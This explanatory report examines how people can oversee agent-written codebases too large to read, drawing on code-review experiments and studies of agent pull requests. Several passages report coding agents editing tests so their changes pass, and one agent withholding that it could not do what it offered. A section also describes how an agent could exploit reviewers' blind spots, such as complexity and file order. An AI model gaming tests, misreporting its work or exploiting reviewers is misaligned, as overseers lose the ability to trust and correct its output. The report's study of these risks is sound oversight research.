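# Overseeing agent-written software too large for any human to review

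## What code review does and why reading everything stops being possible

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change goes into the product. Many software companies and open-source projects practise it in some form. It long depended on experienced programmers being able to read code faster than junior colleagues could write it, which let review keep pace with writing "without anyone designing it to" (*Agentic Code Review*, 2026).

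Coding agents have removed that advantage. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task, edits files, runs commands and submits the change. Teams of agents now write a program's entire source code, called its codebase, in days or months. These codebases run from a hundred thousand to a million lines, and people cannot read that fast. Whoever is responsible for an agent-written codebase has to judge most of it from evidence such as test results, warning counts, risk scores and crash reports. Programmers have no single word for this kind of evidence, so this report uses "oversight signal" for any observation that helps someone judge code without reading all of it.

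### One change, from pull request to release

Suppose a shop's software looks up every price in a database, and someone asks an agent to make the lookups faster. The code is in a repository, which stores every version of every file. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of work where its edits affect nobody else, and changes the lookup function to keep recent prices in memory, in what programmers call a cache. It saves its work as commits, which are labelled snapshots, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version of the code. Some companies call the proposal a diff, after the line-by-line comparison of old and new code that reviewers look at. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the hosting site shows a pull request's description, discussion, commits, changed files and automatic check results on one page.

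Those checks come from continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds the program and runs its tests for every proposed change. Tests are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test that used to pass and now fails points to a regression, something that worked before the change and no longer does. Many projects add static analysis, which automatically inspects code without running it.

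Then a person reads the diff and comments on specific lines. The author replies or amends the code, and they repeat this until the reviewer approves. Google describes three approvals in a book chapter on its own practice. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees to include it, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks that it follows good style. One person often gives all three approvals.

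Merging accepts the change into the main version. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes settings that block a merge until a chosen number of reviewers have approved it and the required checks have passed; another setting cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards. The team then releases the new version to users, whose crashes and complaints reveal some of what the earlier steps missed. If the cached prices cause trouble, the team can revert the change, which means undoing the merge.

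Code review developed around small changes. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish.

### What review is for

Formal code review began as a way to find defects. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a procedure in which a group prepared separately, met to inspect the code, and followed up on the repairs. Modern review is lighter and has more purposes. Reviewers look for bugs, but they also keep the design coherent so that the next person can change the code without surprises. They learn how the system works as they read, and their approval records who accepted the change.

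In 2013 Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, ahead of improving the code's readability and consistency (39%). But 165 of the comments (29%) were about such improvements and 78 (14%) were about defects, the fourth most common of nine categories. Of the defect comments, 65 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong expression in a condition. Six were about high-level problems and five were about security.

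The 14% is a share of comments. It doesn't measure what share of the defects reviewers caught, because nobody counted the ones they missed. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, which excluded silent approvals. Finding one serious bug among six remarks about naming may well justify the hour spent on review. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that even a useful comment may lead to an incomplete fix, and that later edits can undo a good fix.

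Still, other evidence points the same way. Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 Google engineers about a change they had recently put through review. Only two said the comments had found a bug, though all 44 called review at Google valuable. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a later Microsoft paper, by Czerwonka and colleagues, which concluded that reviews there did not catch deep logic errors and were most useful for maintainability and shared knowledge.

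Bacchelli and Bird attribute the shortage of deep findings to reviewers' limited understanding of the code. Their respondents said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Of the programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more specific. With agent-written code, there may be no one who knows the files. *Agentic Code Review* quotes a developer who felt, on opening an agent's pull request, like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The Microsoft study predates coding agents, so it doesn't show how well people review agents' work, but it gives a reason to expect shallow comments.

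The other purposes of review matter because most oversight signals don't serve them. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review chiefly to make developers write code that other developers could understand. A test suite can catch a wrong price without anyone learning how pricing works. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) argues that automating review would look inevitable if it were only about finding defects, but teams have also used it to share knowledge and train junior engineers. Responsibility is also hard to hand to machines, because a person still has to respond when the shop charges the wrong price at three in the morning.

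### How long the reading would take

If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour with enough attention to notice mistakes, a million lines take 2,500 hours, or more than sixty 40-hour weeks for a person who does nothing else. The reading rate is an assumption. At 200 lines an hour the time doubles, and at 800 it halves.

Developers also have other work, and those in Sadowski and colleagues' data spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review. At that rate, 2,500 hours of review would take one developer about 780 weeks, or fifteen years, and a team of twenty about nine months. Both estimates assume that they review nothing else and that the code doesn't change in the meantime.

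Agents keep adding code while people review it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that a team of agents rewriting a large JavaScript tool reached a peak of 1,300 lines a minute, or 78,000 an hour. At 400 lines an hour each, 195 people would have to read at once to keep up. The peak overstates the problem, but a million lines spread evenly over the project's eleven days is still about 3,800 an hour, enough to keep nine or ten people reading day and night. Ten developers who each review for 3.2 hours a week get through 12,800 lines, which the agents produced in about ten minutes at their peak.

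The standard advice is to keep pull requests small, which makes each review easier but doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review. A million lines would make nearly 42,000 pull requests if each had 24 lines, the median at Google. That is about two workdays of changes for all of Google, where more than 25,000 people wrote and reviewed about 20,000 changes on an average workday during the study period.

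A small team can still read one per cent of a million lines, which takes 25 hours, so a lot depends on which one per cent they pick. It is worse if reviewers stop reading but keep approving everything. *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*, a post by a trainer in code review, calls this "code review surrender" and classes it as a failure of capacity. The repository shows the same approval mark whether or not anyone read the code, so the value of a human approval has become uncertain.

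### Faults that no single change contains

Even an unlimited number of reviewers would miss some faults if each saw only one change at a time. In the shop example, the agent that added the cache was careful to change the existing price-update function too, so that updating a price removes the old one from the cache. Meanwhile, a second agent, working on its own branch, wrote a new function that updates many prices at once directly in the database. If an item costs 100 and a customer looks it up, the cache stores 100. When the new function cuts the price to 80 in the database, it leaves the old price in the cache, so the next customer still sees 100.

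Each diff is correct for the code it was based on. The two merge without a conflict, and a reviewer of either one would have no reason to object. The rule that every price update must clear the cache did not exist when the second agent began. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), who give this example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, measured such failures by running the same tests on each change alone and then on the two combined. They counted only the failures that the combination introduced.

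Xia and colleagues got very different results on invented and real cases. In tasks built around 12 real functions from Django, a web framework, a scripted change altered a function while an agent, unaware of the change, wrote code that used it. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. On 417 pairs of pull requests from Django's actual history, it failed in one run of 834. Xia and colleagues suggest that development and review had already made the historical changes compatible before they were merged, and they warn that the failure rate in the constructed tasks does not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. These failures can happen, but how often they do in unreviewed agent work is unknown. A short, accurate description of the other change fixed 82% of the constructed runs, so many of the failures came from missing information.

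Agents work in parallel often enough for it to matter. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of the agent pull requests it studied overlapped in time with others. A replay of 747 pairs produced textual conflicts, where the version-control software cannot combine two sets of edits, in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. These conflicts are in a sense harmless because the software stops and reports them, whereas it lets the stale price through without warning.

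The obvious defence is to test the combined code. GitHub offers a merge queue, which runs the required checks on each pull request together with the latest main version and the requests ahead of it in the queue. These checks would catch the shop's fault only if somebody had written a test that reads a price, runs the bulk update and reads the price again. Reviewers can't compare every change with every other either. The 42,000 small pull requests above form about 870 million pairs, nearly all of them harmless, and Xia and colleagues note that some failures may need three or more changes together.

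Design can decay in the same way, through changes that each look reasonable. In *Party of One for Code Review*, the programmer Kent Beck says that review still serves two purposes when an agent writes the code. One is to check that a change does what he intended, and the other is to catch "structural drift", in which the codebase gradually becomes too tangled for him or the agent to modify. For example, ten agents might each write their own version of the price lookup, and no single diff would show the duplication.

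### Three questions for any signal

A skilled reviewer reading 400 lines an hour spends nine seconds on each line. Automatic tools also take up people's time, because someone has to check their warnings. If a tool issues one warning per hundred lines, a million lines yield 10,000 warnings, and checking them at five minutes each takes 833 hours. That is three seconds a line, a third of the time needed to read everything.

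**How much does a warning, or a pass, tell?** Two measures describe the warnings. Precision is the share of a signal's warnings that point to real defects, and recall is the share of real defects that the signal flags. Suppose a codebase has 1,000 files, 50 of them defective, and a tool flags 40:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 940 | 960 |
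| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. A file picked at random has a 5% chance of being defective. Of the 960 files that the tool passes, 20 are defective, so a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. Precision also depends on how common defects are. Suppose a codebase of the same size has only five defective files, and the tool catches the same share of them and raises false alarms at the same rate. It then flags three defective files and about ten sound ones, and precision falls to roughly 22%. Precision measured on one codebase may therefore be a poor guide to precision on another.

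**Does a check still work when the author is trying to pass it?** Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Passing tests are good evidence of working code when the author was trying to write working code. They are weaker evidence when the author keeps editing until the tests pass, as coding agents commonly do, and weaker still when the author can edit the tests. *Agentic Code Review* warns of agents that change a program's behaviour and then "fix" the test to match, so that the test passes and can no longer detect the change. This can happen without deliberate cheating. In the Django experiments, agents sometimes edited test files, which helped to distort the first results. Xia and colleagues had to discard those edits and grade the code with tests the agents had never seen.

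## Experiments on how much code a person can review well

Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how fast people can read code and still notice mistakes. The early figures come from companies that recorded their own reviews. Later studies planted a known number of defects in code, so they could measure what share the reviewers missed.

### Inspection rates at IBM and Cisco

IBM deliberately kept its inspections slow. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* recommended a team of four: a moderator, the program's designer, its coder and a tester. For systems software, such as parts of an operating system, each member prepared at about 125 lines an hour, and the meeting covered about 150 lines an hour. Most teams found fewer errors after two hours, so Fagan limited meetings to two hours and allowed two a day.

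At those rates, four people would spend a total of about 59,000 hours reviewing a million lines, compared with 2,500 for one reader at 400 lines an hour. Reviews of business programs went faster. At the rates Fagan gives for one such program, a team of four would need about 13,000 hours for the same amount of code.

That program, 4,439 statements written in 1975 at the insurer Aetna, also gave the best result in his paper. Inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors ever found in it, testing found the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. This is much better than later studies report, but it comes from one small program by two programmers, and the 82% combines the design and code inspections. Fagan's teams also included the people who had designed and written the code, so the other inspectors could ask them why it worked as it did.

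The advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time comes from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered the codebase, for a total of 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. It recommends reading no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after an hour.

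Smart Bear sold the review tool that Cisco used, and its founder, according to AgileConnection, was Jason Cohen, who conducted and published the study. The study was also observational rather than randomized, so the large changes may have differed from the small ones in ways other than size, such as containing more routine code.

*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a mikeconley.ca blog post about the full study, describes how Smart Bear counted defects. The records in the tool were unreliable, so the company read the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews. It counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review, including a clearer variable name. Even with this broad definition, 61% of the sampled reviews found no defects.

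The study's main measure, defects found per thousand lines, is a weak guide to what reviewers missed. It depends on how many defects the code contains as well as on the share the reviewer catches, so a low figure could mean careless reading or good code. It also depends on how long the review takes. Reviewers in the study found about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change. At that pace, an hour's review finds 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change and 15 per thousand in a 1,000-line change, though the reviewer finds 15 defects in each.

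Defects found after a review are a better check on its effectiveness. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, combined data from several hundred code inspections with the results of later testing, and related the effort spent per thousand lines to the inspections' effectiveness. This method still misses defects that nobody ever finds, which is less of a problem when researchers plant the defects themselves, because they then know most of what there is to find.

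### Small changes, large changes and planted defects

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment in which each participant was given three changes to review from jEdit, an open-source text editor. The changes already contained a few defects, and the researchers added more. Fifty people finished, in a median time of 84 minutes. Of these, 46 were professionals, and none had ever contributed to jEdit.

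| Lines shown | Defects present | Average found | Share found | Found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3 | 1.76 | 59% | 57 |
| 233 | 10 | 3.50 | 35% | 15 |
| 490 | 9 | 3.16 | 35% | 6 |

The last column, calculated from the others, is defect density, the measure used at Cisco. It falls by almost nine-tenths from the smallest change to the largest, while the share of defects found falls by about two-fifths. Density drops mostly because the researchers put more defects per line into the small change. Reviewers still found a third of the defects in the 490-line change. SmartBear has advertised a white paper with the claim that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines, which readers could mistake for a claim that reviewers of large changes find almost nothing.

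Reading speed is also a poor guide to how well people review. Based on the average times, people read the 31-line change at about 220 lines an hour, the 233-line change at 520 and the 490-line change at 1,230. They found the same share of defects in the two larger changes, although AgileConnection's article suggests that someone reading faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The 490-line change contained a lot of code that had only been moved, which people can skim, so some lines take less work to review than others.

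The defects differed between changes, so Baum and colleagues also compared one kind of mistake that appeared in both a small and a large change. The mistake was passing two values to a function in the wrong order, such as the old and new positions of a column the user is moving. In the small change, 38 of 50 people (76%) noticed it. In the 490-line change, 9 of the 25 people who reviewed it as their first large change (36%) noticed one such mistake.

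The difference affects how likely an approved change is to contain a mistake. Suppose one change in five contains a mistake of this kind, and reviewers approve every change in which they don't notice one. If reviewers catch 76% of the mistakes, an approved change has about a 6% chance of containing one. If they catch 36%, the chance is about 14%, not much below the 20% before review.

It is less clear why people miss more in large changes. They may lose track of the code or put in less effort per line. Baum and colleagues did not find a larger drop in defects found among people with less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. But people with higher working memory scores did find somewhat more "delocalized" defects, which a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The correlation was 0.24 on a scale from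 -1 to 1, compared with about zero for defects visible in one place. The stale price in the shop's cache is an extreme case of a delocalized defect, because its parts lie in two different pull requests.

The experiment probably overstates how well the average reviewer does, because another 37 people gave up during the large reviews, and on average they had done worse on the small one. But all the participants were new to the codebase and had nobody to ask about it, so they are reasonably representative of people reviewing an agent's work.

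### The order of files, and attempts to help

Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether this order matters. They asked 106 people, 72 of whom said they were software developers, to review a change of five files with 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, and a random half of the participants saw those two files swapped.

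One defect denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, although the comment above the code said they should get 10%. Of the 56 people who saw its file first, 34 (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw the file last. The other defect doubled the shipping cost for British customers. It was found by 52% of those who saw its file first and 43% of those who saw it last, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Thirty of the 106 people reviewed about 250 lines and found neither defect.

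Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, 73% said that position had made no difference to whether they found the discount error. The result for that error shows that they were wrong as a group, which is a reason for caution about reviewers' accounts of their own work. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) found a related pattern in real projects in *Does Order Matter?*. Each additional file in a pull request lowers by about 8.7% the odds that any given file gets a comment.

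If the order in which reviewers read code affects how well they review it, a tool could choose a better order. Baum and colleagues compared orders that kept related pieces of code together with orders that scattered them. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour when related code was kept together and 7.0 when it was scattered, but results varied so much between people that the difference could be due to chance. The study had 50 participants, fewer than the 60 or more the researchers wanted.

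Checklists are an older form of help. Fagan gave his inspectors lists of questions, such as whether the code checks every value a keyword can take, and rankings of the most common errors found in recent inspections. He measured the procedure as a whole, so his results don't show how much the lists contributed. Dunsmore and colleagues later designed a reading technique for finding delocalized defects. According to Baum and colleagues, the technique had no significant effect on the share of defects people found, although it saved time in a later experiment by another group.

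Spadini and colleagues tested whether pointing out one bug distracts reviewers from others, by showing some reviewers an existing comment about a bug. According to Fregnan and colleagues, the comment did not make them overlook other kinds of bugs, and it reminded them of a kind they don't usually look for. This is mildly encouraging for tools that comment on code before a person reads it, at least when the comments are correct.

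Showing reviewers what a change affects may help more. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 practitioners and students reviewed faster and found more bugs when they used a tool that traces a change's effects through the rest of the program. The sample was very small, but the tool provides the knowledge of distant code that reviewers of a large codebase lack. By contrast, turning review into a game made no difference to the quality of reviews in an experiment with 183 students.

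### When reviewers know that an AI wrote the code

Reviewers say they treat AI-written changes more strictly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-authored pull requests. Each answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. About 65% reported less initial trust in the AI's changes. If they ran out of time while still unsure about part of a change, 44% said they would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's.

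Respondents also relied more on their own reasoning, and less on test coverage, when deciding whether to approve an AI's change than a human's. For an AI's change, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves most often convinced them, compared with 29% for a human's change. Such reasoning is slow, so reviewers who are short of time would find it hard to keep to this standard.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a questionnaire, in which nobody reviewed any code. The paired questions about human-written and AI-written code appeared on the same page, with the human version always first, which may have led people to exaggerate the contrast. Rahman, Alam and colleagues therefore present the answers as stated judgments and don't claim that AI authorship changed people's behaviour. Of the respondents, 28% said they required about the same evidence in both cases.

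The largest experiment on the question found no such strictness. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a change that included a suggested revision, which they could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the suggestion to a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex.

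This doesn't prove that reviewers ignore authorship. Accepting one suggested edit is a narrower task than approving a whole pull request, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. Two earlier experiments, summarised by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, found differences. Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and the students accepted slightly fewer of those labelled as a machine's. That experiment predates coding agents and concerned an automatic repair tool. Tang and colleagues had 28 people check and repair code from a language model. Those who knew a model had written it did some kinds of checking more thoroughly and performed better.

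*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Tang's participants were also unreliable at recognising machine-written code without being told. It therefore recommends labels that record how code was produced, but warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that nearly every change carries. In an agent-written codebase every change would carry the label, so it could make reviewers more careful in general but couldn't help them decide where to look.

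People can also misjudge code they wrote with an AI's help. In an experiment on security-related programming by Perry and colleagues, also summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, some of the 47 participants had an AI assistant. They wrote less secure code than the others and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment measured security and confidence, so it doesn't show whether people understand code less when they delegate writing it. It does suggest that a developer's assurance about delegated code is weak evidence, which matters when the person who prompted the agent also approves the result.

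A good explanation may also make a reviewer less careful. Agents routinely describe their own changes, and the nearest evidence comes from Cisco, where human authors added notes to guide the reviewer in about 15% of reviews. Reviewers found very few defects in these changes, and often none. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers had stopped thinking because of them. After reading a sample of 300 such reviews, Smart Bear favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or asked about other parts of the code. mikeconley.ca finds the second more convincing and points out that the study doesn't show how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had annotated.

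It is still unclear whether an agent finds its own errors while describing its work, but the human reader is as open to persuasion as when a person wrote the code. Researchers could test the effect of annotations directly by planting defects in annotated and unannotated copies of the same change.

None of these experiments involved an author trying to get bad code approved, but they identify things such an author could exploit. More complex code would make reviewers more likely to accept a mistake. The author could also choose file names to control the order in which reviewers see the files, since Fregnan and colleagues changed that order by renaming files. An agent could do these things without intending to deceive anyone. If its developers trained it to win approvals, the training could favour whatever gets past reviewers, including habits that make defects harder to see.

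### From a few hundred lines to a million

The largest change that Baum and colleagues tested had 490 lines, so a million lines is about 2,000 times as many. People found 59% of the defects in the 31-line change and 35% in the 233-line change, and the share was no lower at 490 lines. Three changes are too few to fit a curve, but reviewers would divide a million lines into pieces anyway, and the experiments give some idea of how well people review each piece.

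Splitting code into small pieces helps reviewers find defects that lie within one piece, but it can separate the parts of a delocalized defect. In the small jEdit change, reviewers could see both the function and the call that passed it the wrong values. If a team had put them into separate pull requests for different reviewers, each reviewer would have seen only half of the mismatch.

Short sessions also don't show the effect of doing this work for months. Baum's participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. That decline happened within about an hour and a half. Fagan thought reviewers recovered after a different activity, and his limit of two meetings a day leaves time for that. Under that limit, a team inspects 600 lines of systems software a day, so a million lines take 1,667 working days,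 or between six and seven years.

Experimenters also plant defects far more densely than they occur in real code. The jEdit changes had between 18 and 97 defects per thousand lines, and one participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Reviewers who find a mistake every few minutes have a reason to keep looking, which they may lack after reading 5,000 sound lines in a row. Baum and colleagues list the effect of high defect density as a topic that still needs research.

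The experiments are more useful for interpreting a sample. Suppose a team reads a random 10,000 lines of a million-line codebase and finds 20 defects. If its reviewers catch between 35% and 59% of defects, the sample contains between 34 and 57, and the whole codebase perhaps 3,400 to 5,700. The team could instead measure its own detection rate by planting defects in the sample and counting how many its reviewers find. The estimate would still be too low if real defects are harder to notice than planted ones, and it would mostly miss faults that depend on code outside the sample.

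## What public repositories show about agent-written changes

Public repositories show what happens to real changes, whereas experiments measure how well people review code when a researcher asks them to. Researchers can follow a change because GitHub keeps its pull request, the comments and the later history of the code. Since 2025, public repositories have held enough agent-written changes for researchers to compare them with human-written ones.

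### How researchers study the record

Most of these studies use a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It lists 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Collection stopped on 1 August 2025. The dataset includes comments, reviews and diffs for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories that each had more than 100 GitHub stars, which are roughly like bookmarks.

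According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the AIDev dataset identifies agents' work by the account that opened the pull request, a label added by the agent's platform, or a note in the commit. If a developer deletes the note, the dataset may label the agent's code as human-written.

The human side of the comparison has the same problem. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, drew its human pull requests from the same popular repositories. For *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues checked the human sample and removed 1,044 pull requests that bots or agents had written, about one in six, leaving 5,574. Keeping them would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

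To find out whether a change introduced a bug, researchers usually work backwards from the fix. The standard method is SZZ, named after its inventors' initials. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as tracing a bug-fixing commit back to the commits that introduced the bug. A program searches for commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "crash", then looks up which earlier commits added the lines that each fix replaced.

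In the shop example, if a later fix rewrites a faulty line in the cached lookup, SZZ traces the bug to the commit that added the cache. The basic method can't trace the stale-price bug, because the fix adds a new line that makes the bulk update clear the cache and replaces no old line. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) tested versions of SZZ on fixes whose developers had named the commit that introduced the bug. One widely used version had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, so most of the commits it flagged had not introduced the bug, and it missed a third of those that had.

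Earlier studies of human-written code give some idea of what to expect when review is limited. Farrag summarises several of them in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). McIntosh and colleagues (2014) linked low review coverage (the share of changes that are reviewed) to more defects after release. Kononenko and colleagues (2015) studied bugs in reviewed changes at Mozilla and linked review quality to the reviewers' workload, their experience and the number of participants. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found more defects in parts of a program whose reviewers lacked expertise in them. These are correlations, and neglected code may be worse for reasons other than a lack of review. Still, a large agent-written codebase is likely to have low coverage, busy reviewers and few experts.

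### Who reviews agents' changes

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Of the 12,975 that had one, agents alone commented on 59%, people alone on 10%, and both on 31%. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 40%, but its counts give 31%.) People commented on 16% of all the agent pull requests.

This looks like a collapse of human oversight until one compares it with how people treat each other's changes. Duma and colleagues made that comparison in repositories that had both kinds:

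| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any comment | 71% | 65% |
| At least one comment by a person | 30% | 31% |
| Share of people's comments that are commands to an agent | 26% | 2% |
| People's other comments, per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, also leaves out commands to other automatic tools. People took part in about the same share of both groups of changes, but many of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent. That left fewer comments that could be judgments of the code, and even these include remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

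The 61% also depends on which repositories were sampled. In repositories where the sample included both human and agent pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 74% in the other repositories.

In this study, a pull request with no comments counts as unreviewed, even if someone read the whole diff and approved it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments, which matches the size of AIDev's table of general discussion comments. AIDev keeps verdicts such as "approve" in a separate table. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of AIDev's pull requests. The share that looks unreviewed can therefore be 61% or 91%, depending on which comments a researcher counts, and neither figure measures how much code people read.

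It is also unclear whether reviewers are becoming less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Over the same period, the approval rate for human pull requests in the same repositories fell. The paper interprets this as habituation under a growing workload. The reviewers may also have learned which changes they could trust, and approval rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

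*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development, and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. This could happen even if reviewers were working as hard as before. If they wrote the same number of comments on about twice as much code, each line would get half the attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It found that agents' pull requests got less review than people's, but that their review coverage was improving.

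*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code, from 300 projects that used AI reviewers. Only 6,519 were conversations a person started about an agent's code. These were 11.8% longer than people's conversations about human-written code, but some of the extra length was wasted. In one, an agent offered to move some of its edits into a separate pull request, but didn't admit that it couldn't create one until the reviewer asked where it was.

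Requests for explanation made up 17% of people's opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human code. This is a loss if review is also meant to teach people how the system works.

Comments on agent-written code also led to changes more slowly. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change in the merged code after the first round of human comments. For agent-written code, the figure was 17.5%, mostly because two-thirds of the conversations continued into further rounds with the agent.

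Developers seem to give less weight to an agent's review comments than to a person's. In the projects Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the specific edits that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of pull requests on which only AI reviewers had commented, compared with 68% of those with only human comments. When an AI reviews an agent's change, it is often the same product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found recognisable AI reviews on 248,641 of 2.83 million agent pull requests (8.8%), and in 84% of those cases the same product wrote and reviewed the change.

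### What reviewers know about the rest of the code

A human reviewer can also supply knowledge that isn't in the diff. On one agent's pull request, a reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", referring to a function that already existed in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag wrote a program to find such comments and ran it on 92,042 human comments about agents' changes, from pull requests opened up to September 2026.

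It found that 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change. Only 1.1% of comments had names that matched something in an unrelated repository of similar size, so coincidence explains few of the matches. The program misses many references, and the true share is perhaps 9% or 10% after correcting for its measured errors.

Comments were more likely to name outside code in larger repositories, with the odds rising 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Most of the increase was between small and mid-sized repositories. Above 1,500 files, Farrag found no clear trend, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or a fall.

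Comments with such pointers became more common in larger repositories, for both human and agent changes. The increase was slightly larger for agents, but that difference disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Farrag had expected agents to need the pointers more than people do as a repository grows, because an agent works from only the part of the code it has found. The increases may be similar because people and agents both have more code to overlook in a larger project.

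A reviewer can comment that a change duplicates an existing function only if they know the function exists. Nearly all the repositories in this study have people who know at least part of the code. In a codebase that agents wrote from the start, there may be nobody to write such comments and prevent duplicated code.

### What happens after the merge

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared AIDev's 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 by people and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The merged shares below come from the paper's counts:

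| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median lines changed | "Reverted" within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Codex's revert rate is about half the human rate, and Devin's is about a quarter higher than the human rate. The other three agents' rates are too close to the human rate to distinguish from it. An average over all five agents is misleading because Codex accounts for three-quarters of their merged changes. Together, the agents have a revert rate of 7.7%, well below the human rate, but without Codex the rate is 13%, slightly above it.

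The table uses quotation marks because Kraishan did not check whether anyone had undone the change itself. A change counts as reverted if a later commit modified the same main file and its message mentioned a revert. That commit may have undone somebody else's work. Files that many people edit will collect more such commits, whoever wrote the original change, so the 11.5% doesn't mean that projects undid one human change in nine.

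Codex's advantage also comes from a comparison that is partly between different projects. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, in which agents had opened 9,750 pull requests. But the revert figure for Codex covers 17,756 merged changes, so at least 8,000 of them must come from other repositories, where reverts may be rarer for reasons unrelated to Codex.

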